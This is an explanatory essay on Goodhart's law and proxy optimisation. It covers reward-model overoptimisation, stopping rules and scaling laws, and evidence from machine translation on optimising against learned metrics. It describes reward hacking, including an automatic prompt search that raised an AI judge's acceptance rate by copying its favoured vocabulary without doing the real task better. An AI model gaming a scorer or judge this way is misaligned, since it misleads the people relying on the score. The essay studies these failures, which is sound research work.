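Selecting by score still helps, since a random applicant has an average quality of 0, and it helps more in a larger pool. But only half of each increase in the top score reflects higher quality. In general, the top scorer's quality equals the best applicant's quality multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. If tuning raised that correlation from 0.71 to 0.9, the quality of the dean's choice would rise from 2.29 to 2.92.

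A search over many weights inflates its result in the same way, though testing on a fresh sample reveals that inflation. But here the error may be in the formula itself, and a fresh sample would not reveal it. If the formula overrates people who publish many short papers, it will overrate them again next year.

The dean can correct her expectations by halving every applicant's score, but this doesn't change their order. A correction changes her choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 4.0 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3.5 on a longer record, with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected qualities are 4.0/2 = 2.0 and 3.5/1.25 = 2.8, so she should hire the second.

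The score is also a weaker guide among high-scoring applicants. The correlation of 0.71 drops to 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, for normal distributions, the correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. If quality has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the expected quality of a case with a high score *m* is about

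$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

They call this case benign because quality keeps rising with the score even as the correlation fades. They assume that quality varies more than the error does, which guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive. But *a* + *c* is the covariance between score and quality across all cases. So as long as everything is normally distributed, a formula that correlates positively with quality on ordinary cases won't become harmful under stronger selection.

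### When the error has a long tail

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that quality lies between 0 and 1 while errors can be far larger. To score above 10, a perfect applicant needs an error above 9, and the worst applicant needs one above 10. The dean's result depends on how much more common errors above 9 are than errors above 10. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect applicant is to pass a threshold than the worst one.

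| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1 and the exponential error a mean of 1. For the power law, the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*^2.5, for *x* of at least 1.)

With normal errors, raising the threshold filters out weak applicants more and more strictly. With exponential errors, raising it makes no further difference, so expected quality levels off. With power-law errors, the filter gets weaker as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that expected quality in this last case rises at first but later falls back to the average of the whole pool, so extremely strict selection gives the same expected quality as picking at random.

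Their results for other combinations also depend on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

| Quality | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law with the thicker tail | Power law | The score becomes an excellent guide |
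| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers |
| No lower limit | Power law, with a thicker tail for worse cases | Quality falls without limit |

In every row but the last, the error is assumed to be independent of quality. In the last row, the lowest-quality cases are the most likely to get an enormous score by mistake. Ordinary accuracy checks would miss this, because the error still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. The essay-grading software that rewards gibberish may have this kind of error.

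A thicker tail doesn't always do more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors coincide with low quality, and stricter selection drives quality to its minimum of zero. Quality falls faster there when the error has a thinner tail. The harm in their example depends on which cases get the large errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on selection for the third row. If the score and quality have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is too strict as a general rule. In one of their examples where quality also follows a power law, selection became counterproductive only at about one case in four million, although the formula gives a limit of one in 256.

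They also simulated a recommender system whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them. The score underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, score and quality had a correlation of 0.8. The highest-scoring setting had a quality of 986, while the highest quality of any setting was 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, so it shows only that choosing the highest-scoring setting can be disastrous even when score and quality are highly correlated.

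The designer of a weighted sum can partly control how extreme its errors get. If the sum uses raw counts of papers or citations, a single extreme count can decide the total. Rating each component from 0 to 10, or capping the count, prevents errors of that size, but everyone above the cap then gets the same score for that component.

### Four ways to lose the connection

The calculations so far assume that the applicants do not change and the dean only chooses among them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which require someone to change the things being scored.

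Hiring from the 1,000 applicants was an example of regressional Goodhart, because selecting for a high score also selected for a large error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this can't be avoided with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in building AI agents, considers it the easiest of the four kinds to beat, because one can use Bayes's theorem to allow for the error. Both are right, since the dean can use the theorem to correct her estimate of the person she hired, but usually can't use it to find out who the best applicant was.

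Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which the formula no longer holds. Suppose a lecturer's *p* papers a year are worth *p* − 0.05*p*² to the university, because quality suffers when people publish too much. Among lecturers with up to four papers, a weight of about 0.8 per paper fits this well. For someone with 20 papers, the formula gives 16 points for work that is worth nothing. The relationship can also change abruptly. In chess, a king hidden in the corner is safe in the middlegame but often badly placed in the endgame, so a weight fitted to middlegames often gives the wrong score in endgames. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the change doesn't show up in ordinary cases.

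In causal Goodhart, raising a component doesn't raise quality, even though the two were correlated before. The bonus for trading queens in chess was an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives another, involving reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. If the reward model rewards length, optimising against it produces longer answers that are no more informative. Padding some answers and asking readers to compare them with the unpadded versions would reveal this problem, but a large sample of existing answers doesn't.

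Adversarial Goodhart requires someone else with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version after a supposed episode in colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A lecturer who splits one paper into three is similar, because the dean's formula gave her the incentive. In the other version, the incentive comes from elsewhere. A firm that sells places on author lists wants money rather than a high rank at the university, but it profits because the dean selects on publications. Gao and colleagues expected their experiments to miss adversarial effects because their models weren't capable enough to plan them, so they warned against extrapolating the results.

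### What the formula leaves out

Lecturers have limited time. If the dean's formula doesn't count mentoring, they can raise their scores by spending less time on it and more on work the formula does count. No choice of weights for the existing components will prevent this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their main example, the total value of a recommender system is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they score the system only on revenue and engagement.

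The next table follows one possible course, from a starting point with high diversity and well-being.

| Advertising and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves on its starting point, because the starting point neglected advertising and engagement. After the second row, each extra point of score lowers diversity and well-being by more than a point. By the end, the score is at its maximum, but the total is lower than before optimisation started.

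Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles in a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise the score by reducing it. As the final total of 14.1 shows, this isn't necessarily a disaster, because the attributes may start close to their minimums.

Their main theorem applies when people value every attribute, raising any attribute uses up some of a shared resource, and the system raises the score as high as it can go. Optimising any incomplete score then pushes the total below any given level, provided that an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if no attribute can go to an extreme while the total stays above some fixed level. If papers and mentoring are worth the same and trade off one for one, this last condition fails, because lecturers can move any amount of effort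 to papers without changing the total. If each extra paper takes away more mentoring than the last, the total eventually falls.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the unmeasured attributes. Designers can do this without knowing what diversity is worth, but they need to detect when it changes. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 would also have blocked all improvement, because the system was already using all the available attention. If both had started at 5, the system would have had enough spare attention to raise advertising and engagement from 1 to 5 and reach the best total of 20.

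The other remedy is for people to revise the score at regular intervals as they see what is getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in theory even if the system behaves as badly as the score permits. According to a NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the system has to move slowly enough for people to intervene, and the paper also considers combining the two remedies. A dean who revises her formula each summer is using this remedy, but a mentoring scheme may collapse within a year.

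### The angle between proxy and true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why quality often rises before it falls. A reinforcement learning program takes each action in each situation with a certain frequency, counting later steps for less. Its total reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation, then adding the results. The achievable sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each set of rewards corresponds to a direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

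For example, a lecturer's work might vary in two dimensions, extra papers and neglect of her students. Her score is the number of extra papers, and her true value is that number minus neglect, so the directions in which score and value increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. She can write the first extra paper in her free time without neglecting anyone, which raises both score and value from 0 to 1. Her free time is then gone, so the next paper adds two units of neglect, raising her score to 2 but lowering her value to 0.

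Each new wall turns the path further away from the direction of the proxy, so the score rises more slowly for the distance travelled. Karwowski and colleagues use this as a warning sign. The designer chooses an angle θ that the true angle surely doesn't exceed, and stops training when

$$\frac{\text{rise in score}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta,$$

with the score scaled so that a step straight in its own direction gives a ratio of 1. For the lecturer, the ratio is 1 before the wall and 1/√5, or 0.45, along it. With θ at 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71, so the rule stops her exactly at the wall. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a limit of 0.34 and let her continue.

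The researchers tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds, true rewards and proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. This share depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it had been given a correct angle. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if most would still rise. The loss was smaller when the proxy and true reward were close. The rule therefore makes most sense where a drop in quality would be much worse than a missed improvement. It is also difficult to apply to a large system, because the designer has to estimate both the angle and the frequencies.

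### A small step can do the damage

Developers of language models often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of producing each output to the old model's. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines what this limit guarantees.

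If the scorer's errors lie within a range of width *W*, a move of distance *d* can change the average gap between score and quality by at most

$$W\sqrt{d/2}.$$

With scores and quality both between 0 and 1, *W* is at most 2, so a distance of 0.02 can add at most 0.2 to the gap. Quality can still fall within this limit. For example, it falls by 0.1 if the score rises by 0.1 and the gap by 0.2. The limit also quickly becomes useless as the distance grows. Sampling four answers and keeping the best-scoring one moves the distribution by up to 0.64, which raises the limit to 1.13. If the scorer was right on average to begin with, the gap can't exceed 1, so a limit of 1.13 rules nothing out.

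Optimising a score separates it from quality when it moves towards answers that the scorer overrates more than others. The size of the error alone doesn't determine whether this happens. If a scorer gives every answer 0.3 points too many, the scores are wrong but the order is right, so optimising against them does no harm.

Wahi shows this with three equally likely answers. All three are worthless, but the scorer gives one of them a full point, so the average gap between score and quality is 0.33. A new distribution that makes the overrated answer less likely lowers the gap to 0.15, although it is a distance of 0.28 from the original. Another makes that answer slightly more likely and raises the gap to 0.40, although it is only 0.013 away.

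His second example has five possible answers. The most common one has a quality of 0, and the best one, with a quality of 0.9, comes up 16% of the time. Scorer A mainly overrates two rare answers, and scorer B mainly overrates the most common one. The table shows the average score and quality when a system samples several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

| Answers sampled | Scorer A: score | Scorer A: quality | Scorer B: score | Scorer B: quality |
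|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With scorer A, a limit on sampling works well because the system finds the good common answers before the overrated rare ones. With scorer B, limiting how far the system moves from its starting point can't help, because quality drops by over 40% as soon as the system chooses between two answers.

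Wahi reports a similar case in a real system, where an automatic search revised a language model's instructions. One revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge tended to accept. The system was no more precise at finding defects, its actual task. Limiting the number of edits wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since a one-line instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour.

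### The rise-and-fall curve

Gao and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of this pattern in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised answers against the proxies. As the answers moved away from the starting model, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The fall was smaller with larger proxy models and more training data, but they found no simple law for how the amount of data affected the curve.

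Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from *N* comparisons between pairs of answers. If the system may move a distance *K*, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

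The first limit follows from the same arithmetic as the 1,000 applicants. Keeping the best of *n* answers moves a distance of at most about log *n*, and the best of *n* normal draws is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average. The second limit comes from the data, because *N* comparisons involve at most 2*N* answers and give the system no information about the rest. The system therefore can't do better than find the best relevant answer among those 2*N*.

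The permitted distance *K* should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing *K* by about 2.3. Moving beyond this limit gains nothing in theory and may reduce quality in practice. Doubling the largest possible gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, for example by going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any number of sampled answers up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log *N* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log *N* explained 99.0%, so this series hardly distinguishes the two. The square root of *N* explained 80.3%, and *N* itself 57.1%. With larger proxies,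 the square root of log *N* had a clearer advantage over log *N*. With noisy labels, log *N* fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

A developer could reach these peaks by knowing exactly when to stop optimising. The researchers found them using the gold score, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have. They simulated optimisation by selecting or reweighting existing answers, without training a new model, and no human judged the results.

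The fall in quality in Gao's curves also suggests that the errors of learned reward models aren't normally distributed, since quality would have kept rising if they were. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also assumes that quality itself is normally distributed, and they list more general distributions as future work.

### When optimisation preserves quality

Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial exceptions, no proxy is guaranteed to be safe against every possible policy. A guarantee therefore has to restrict what the optimiser can reach. If the score ranks everything the optimiser can reach in the same order as quality does, picking the highest score is safe however long the search continues.

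Few formulas are that good, but under weaker conditions quality can still rise with the score, though more slowly. Large errors in the score have to be rarer than large differences in quality, and they mustn't be concentrated among the worst cases. Anything that competes with the measured components for time or money has to be in the formula or protected in some other way. Raising a component has to improve the thing being scored, and the weights have to remain appropriate at the values the optimiser reaches. If the formula scores people, they must also have no easier way to raise their scores than doing better work.

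The dean can't confirm most of this on a random sample of lecturers, because it will contain few of the extreme cases that optimisation produces. She can ask her panel to judge the highest scorers separately each year, without seeing their scores. If the top scores keep rising and the panel's judgements don't, she should stop rewarding further increases. If she waited for the scores to level off, she would act too late, because with Wahi's scorer A they were still rising long after quality had begun to fall.

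## Does closer agreement with human judges make a metric safer to optimise?

Machine translation offers unusually direct evidence on this question because researchers have fitted metrics to human judgements, trained translation systems to score well on those metrics, and asked people to compare the resulting translations.

### Fitting Meteor to human rankings

*Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) describes a version of the Meteor metric that weights content words, such as "proposal", differently from function words, such as "the". To score a translation, the program first pairs its words and phrases with those of a reference translation, using the same four types of match as Meteor-Next. If several pairings are possible, it takes the one that covers the most words, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest unbroken chunks.

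It then calculates precision and recall:

$$P=\frac{\sum_i w_i\big(\delta\,m_i(h_c)+(1-\delta)\,m_i(h_f)\big)}{\delta\,|h_c|+(1-\delta)\,|h_f|},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\big(\delta\,m_i(r_c)+(1-\delta)\,m_i(r_f)\big)}{\delta\,|r_c|+(1-\delta)\,|r_f|}.$$

Here *h* is the translation and *r* is the reference, and the subscripts *c* and *f* mark their content words and function words. *m*ᵢ(*h*_c) is the number of content words in the translation covered by matches of type *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that type, and |*h*_c| is the translation's total number of content words. The parameter δ sets how much content words count.

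Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal" and δ is 0.75, so that a content word counts three times as much as a function word. A translation that drops the second "the" has a recall of 2.5/2.75, or 0.91, while one that drops "proposal" has a recall of 2/2.75, or 0.73.

As in Meteor-Next, the rest of the formula is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, *PR*/(α*P* + (1 − α)*R*), reduced by a penalty for scrambled word order. A higher α gives recall more weight, and β and γ control the penalty.

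As with Meteor-Next, Denkowski and Lavie tried every parameter setting on a grid and kept the one with the highest Kendall's tau against human rankings. The word matches don't depend on the parameters, so a program can find them once and then recalculate the scores for each combination with little computation. To check the method, they tuned on rankings from 2009 and tested on rankings from 2010. The table compares the new version with its predecessor, Meteor 1.2.

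| Target language | 2009 (tuning), version 1.2 | 2009 (tuning), version 1.3 | 2010 (new), version 1.2 | 2010 (new), version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.258 | 0.276 | 0.320 | 0.343 |
| French | 0.414 | 0.437 | 0.370 | 0.384 |
| Spanish | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.310 | 0.326 |
| Czech | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| German | 0.152 | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.155 |

Agreement on the tuning data rose for all five languages. On new data it rose for English, French and Spanish but fell for Czech and German. German had the largest gain on the tuning data and the largest loss on the new data. Denkowski and Lavie attribute this overfitting to the small number of systems that translated into these two languages and the poor quality of their output. For the official Ranking version, they tuned on both years together.

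*Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) tests the metrics on new rankings from the following year, reporting how well each metric's order of the competing systems correlated with the human order. For translation from European languages into English, the average correlation was 0.82 for the Ranking version and 0.69 for BLEU. But for translation out of English, it was 0.63 for the Ranking version and 0.70 for BLEU. If closer agreement makes a metric safer to optimise, the Ranking version should be safer than BLEU at least for translation into English.

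### Training a translation system against Meteor

The statistical translation systems of that time generated many candidate translations of each sentence and used the one with the highest internal score. This score was a weighted sum of measurements, such as how common the phrases were as translations of the original and how natural the English was. A procedure called minimum error rate training (MERT) set these weights so that the chosen translations scored as high as possible on a metric. Translation researchers call this tuning, but it is optimisation against the formula, because the metric's own weights stay fixed.

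The metric changes only when a different candidate has the highest internal score, so it gives no useful slope for the optimiser. But each candidate's internal score changes linearly as the internal weights move in any one direction. MERT can therefore calculate exactly where the top candidate changes, compare the metric between those points, and pick the best setting in that direction.

Denkowski and Lavie trained an Urdu-to-English system against four versions of Meteor and some older metrics. Three versions had parameters fitted to people's rankings, adequacy ratings or post-editing (HTER). The fourth, the Tuning version, used round numbers chosen for balance, with a β of 1, a weight of 1 for exact matches, and 0.5 for everything else. They ran MERT three times for each metric and averaged the results on two new sets of texts. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. TER is the number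 of edits needed per 100 words of the reference, so lower is better.

| System trained against | α | Newswire, BLEU | Newswire, TER | Weblogs, BLEU | Weblogs, TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor, Ranking version | 0.85 | 19.28 | 94.64 | 14.34 | 98.86 |
| Meteor, Adequacy version | 0.75 | 22.86 | 77.27 | 16.76 | 81.63 |
| Meteor, Tuning version | 0.50 | 24.89 | 69.54 | 18.07 | 73.83 |
| Meteor, HTER version | 0.40 | 25.23 | 66.71 | 18.12 | 70.47 |
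| BLEU | – | 23.67 | 72.48 | 17.10 | 76.28 |
| TER | – | 25.35 | 59.72 | 17.07 | 64.32 |

The Ranking version produced by far the worst scores. Denkowski and Lavie blame biased parameters, such as a higher weight on recall than on precision, which can steer the search towards "pathological translations".

The arithmetic is simple if one ignores word order and counts every word equally. For a translation of *h* words and a reference of *r* words, of which *m* match, the harmonic mean becomes

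$$F=\frac{m}{\alpha r+(1-\alpha)h}.$$

An extra word adds only 1 − α to the denominator, so it raises the score on average if its chance of matching is above (1 − α)*F*. When *F* is 0.6, the threshold is 9% under the Ranking version and 30% under the Tuning version.

Suppose the reference has 20 words and a 20-word translation matches 12 of them. The translation's *F* is 0.60 under both versions. If the system adds ten words and two of them match, *F* rises to 0.65 under the Ranking version but falls to 0.56 under the Tuning version. TER doubles from 40 to 80, because correcting the translation would now require deleting the extra words.

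The ranked translations help explain why the sweep produced a high α. Denkowski and Lavie point out that most of the systems in these evaluations had been trained against BLEU, and that the fitted parameters exaggerate whatever differences remained between their outputs. BLEU measures the share of a translation's words and short word sequences that also appear in the reference, so padding lowers the score. If few of the ranked translations had much padding, the rankings contained little evidence of how bad padding is. Buro avoided games between strong Othello players for a similar reason.

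BLEU and TER both improve steadily as α falls, on both sets of texts. The other parameters also differ between the versions, so this doesn't isolate the effect of α. The results suggest that fitting a metric to human data wasn't the problem in itself, since the HTER version was also fitted to human work and did slightly better than the hand-set one.

However, these results are all automatic scores, and nobody read the translations. BLEU and TER both penalise padding, so they were bound to show a large loss. Under Meteor 1.2, the system trained against the Ranking version scored almost the same as the BLEU-trained one on newswire (49.78 against 50.45) and higher on weblogs (42.75 against 41.86).

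The Tuning version's lead over BLEU may also be partly luck. Denkowski and Lavie used these experiments to choose which version to enter in a competition, and training against BLEU was surprisingly ineffective in them. On newswire, the system trained against TER had a higher BLEU score than the one trained against BLEU.

### When people compared the translations

In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) trained Chinese-to-English and Arabic-to-English translation systems, with 14 and 16 internal weights respectively, against many versions of BLEU, Meteor and TER. They then showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a reference and two systems' translations of the same sentence, and asked which translation was easier to read and better conveyed the reference's meaning. Each comparison covered 200 sentences, with three workers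 judging each sentence and a weighted majority vote combining their judgements.

They used an earlier Ranking version of Meteor, fitted to human rankings from 2007, with an even higher α of 0.95. TERp is a version of TER that also recognises synonyms and paraphrases, and TERpA is TERp with edit costs fitted to human judgements. The table shows some of the comparisons, with the preferred system first.

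| Source language | Systems trained against | Preferred the first | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | BLEU or Meteor Ranking | 62.0% | below 0.001 |
| Arabic | BLEU or standard Meteor | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | BLEU or Meteor Ranking with α = 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.47 |
| Arabic | TERp or BLEU | 51.0% | 0.42 |
| Chinese | Meteor Ranking or TERp | 60.0% | 0.003 |
| Chinese | BLEU or TERp | 57.5% | 0.02 |
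| Chinese | BLEU or Meteor Ranking | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Chinese | TERpA or TERp | 50.5% | 0.47 |

The clearest result is the 62% preference for BLEU over the Ranking version in Arabic. The comparison of TERpA with TERp is the most relevant to this question, because the two metrics belong to the same family and only TERpA was fitted to human judgements. Readers saw no difference between the systems trained on them. Earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with human judges better than BLEU, yet readers of the Chinese texts preferred the BLEU-trained system.

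Cer and colleagues conclude that a metric's higher correlation with human judgements doesn't imply that systems trained against it will translate better. They still recommend BLEU and the closely related NIST for training.

Only three of the 25 reported comparisons reached the 5% level. The *p*-values are one-sided, and the table always puts the preferred system first, so about two would have reached that level by chance alone. The Arabic result would survive a correction for this, but the 57.5% result would not. The null results are also weak evidence, because a test on 200 sentences would detect a true 55% preference for one system only about a third of the time.

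The result of training also depends partly on chance. When Cer and colleagues trained five Chinese systems against TERp from different random starting points, the systems' BLEU scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for training against BLEU. The TERp system that readers judged may therefore have been worse than a typical one.

Three of the comparisons changed only α. In each, readers preferred the system trained with α = 0.5 to the one trained with the original, higher value. It won 54.5% of the votes in Chinese, and 54.0% and 51.5% in the two Arabic comparisons. In total it won 320 of 600 votes, or 53%, which is about 1.6 standard errors above half. The automatic scores differed far more. Setting α to 0.5 in the standard version lowered the TER of the Chinese translations from 84.7 to 74.9. Readers may have disliked the bias towards recall, but much less than the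 differences in BLEU and TER would lead one to expect.

### A metric that did improve translations

Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, found the opposite with their own metric, TESLA. It matches single words and sequences of two and three words, and gives partial credit for similar ones. Each function word in a sequence cuts the sequence's weight to a tenth. For each length, TESLA combines precision and recall with an α of 0.8, nearly as high as in Meteor 1.3's Ranking version.

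The simpler version, TESLA-M, averages the results for the three lengths. TESLA-F adds matches between longer phrases and a measure of fluency, and combines all of these with weights fitted to human rankings. In a 2010 evaluation, both agreed with people better than BLEU on translation into English, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 against 0.89. For translation out of English, TESLA-M reached 0.93, while TESLA-F, with its fitted weights, fell to 0.76, below BLEU's 0.80.

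Liu and colleagues trained the Joshua translation system against each metric and had four judges per language rank its translations of 200 sentences. The table shows how often the judges preferred each version in the comparisons with BLEU. In the remaining cases they saw no difference.

| Source language | TESLA-M preferred | BLEU preferred | TESLA-F preferred | BLEU preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
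| French | 52.1% | 29.1% | 52.3% | 28.0% |
| Spanish | 50.6% | 31.0% | 50.8% | 24.4% |
| German | 36.9% | 28.1% | 35.3% | 27.3% |

Liu and colleagues report that all these differences are significant at the 1% level. For German, this holds only if four judges' opinions of the same sentence count as independent evidence, and those judges barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.10). The French and Spanish results would be significant even with one vote per sentence.

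TESLA-F's fitted weights made little difference. It beat TESLA-M clearly only in Spanish, so most of the improvement came from what both versions measure.

BLEU and TER would have ranked the systems wrongly. In French, the TESLA-M system scored worse than the BLEU-trained system on both BLEU (0.501 against 0.524) and TER (0.636 against 0.603). Across the three languages, the TESLA-M translations averaged 26.6 words, compared with 22.4 for the BLEU-trained systems and 22 for the human references. Yet Liu and colleagues saw no tendency to ramble in the longer translations, while the BLEU and TER systems often dropped useful words. For example, in a sentence about whether the state could act, they wrote "without money" where the TESLA systems wrote "without this money".

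### Eight entries with the same system

Also in 2011, the organisers of WMT, an annual workshop on machine translation, tested whether better metrics produce better translations when a system is optimised to them (*Invitation-only Task*, 2011). Each team of metric designers received the same Urdu-to-English version of the translation system Joshua, trained it against their own metric, and returned its translations of 883 sentences. The organisers added two systems trained against BLEU. People then compared the translations, making more than 1,300 comparisons per system.

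| System trained against | Won or tied | Won outright |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four references | 79% | 28% |
| BLEU, one reference | 77% | 27% |
| Meteor, Tuning version | 76% | 27% |
| CDER | 76% | 26% |
| SemPOS/BLEU | 74% | 29% |
| DCP | 73% | 27% |
| TESLA-F | 68% | 28% |
| ROSE | 5% | 0% |

No entrant clearly beat BLEU. In the direct comparison with the four-reference BLEU system, judges preferred Meteor 11% of the time and BLEU 9%, and saw no difference in the rest. Readers therefore couldn't detect the lead that the Tuning version had in Denkowski and Lavie's automatic scores. Denkowski and Lavie hadn't entered the Ranking version, so human judges didn't evaluate it in this competition.

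The system trained against TESLA-F lost to the four-reference BLEU system by 19% to 32%, a significant difference. In the workshop's separate test of agreement with human judges on translation into English, TESLA-F had averaged 0.86, well above BLEU's 0.69. ROSE had averaged 0.70, about the same as BLEU, but the system trained against it produced overlong and faulty translations that lost almost every comparison. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspect an implementation error, so this result isn't good evidence against ROSE as a metric.

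They also suggest that the other systems came out so close because Urdu is hard to translate and people may be poor at telling one bad translation from another. Leaving out comparisons with the human reference, 47% of the judgements were ties, compared with 21% for individual systems on European languages.

### Why the experiments disagree

A metric's correlation with human judgements is an average over the translations that people happened to judge. Training moves a system in one direction, so the result depends on what the metric rewards in that direction and on where the system starts.

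In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the BLEU-trained systems dropped words that readers wanted. A metric that favoured recall pushed the system towards including them, which was an improvement up to a point. A system trained on other data or with a higher α may add words beyond that point. TESLA also gives a padding word little credit unless its neighbours match too, whereas Meteor matches single words and accounts for broken sequences only through its penalty. This may be why similar values of α had different effects, but nobody has tested it by changing one feature at a time.

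The system also has to be able to produce what the metric rewards. TER counts moving a whole phrase as one edit, while the simpler word error rate doesn't allow such moves. But Cer and colleagues found that systems trained against the two were almost interchangeable, probably because their system couldn't reorder phrases well enough to benefit. It could change the length of its output much more easily. A feature can therefore improve a metric's agreement with people without affecting training, while a small flaw elsewhere in the metric can have a large effect.

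Language and system matter as well. TESLA won in three European languages and lost in Urdu, in both cases with Joshua. Liu and colleagues left open whether TESLA would beat BLEU with the kind of phrase-based system that Cer and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues were also testing their own metric, whereas the workshop organisers ran the human evaluation for Urdu.

The human evidence suggests that a metric's closer agreement with human judges sometimes comes with better translations after training, but doesn't predict them reliably enough to replace a test of the trained system.

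### Learned metrics at WMT24 and WMT25

Translation systems are now mostly language models, and many of the metrics are neural networks too. COMET, one of the most widely used, is a network trained on human judgements of translations, so it has no short formula whose weights a person could read.

Developers can use such a metric without retraining their system. In quality-estimation reranking, the system generates several candidates and keeps the one that scores highest on a metric that needs no reference. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, it scores each candidate against the others as if they were references, and keeps the one with the highest average. Both methods select by score, like the dean choosing among 1,000 applicants.

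*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an automatic ranking of translation systems based on the average of two learned metrics, one of them from the COMET family. Unbabel-Tower70B, which had used COMET in minimum Bayes risk decoding, came first in all 11 language pairs. In the human evaluation, it was among the winners in eight, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine. For English to Spanish, people gave Unbabel's system 88.9 out of 100 and the best system 93.4. The organisers think the automatic ranking probably favoured Unbabel's system because both relied on COMET.

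The system was still the best any participant had submitted, so optimising against COMET hadn't ruined it, but its lead was smaller than the automatic ranking had indicated.

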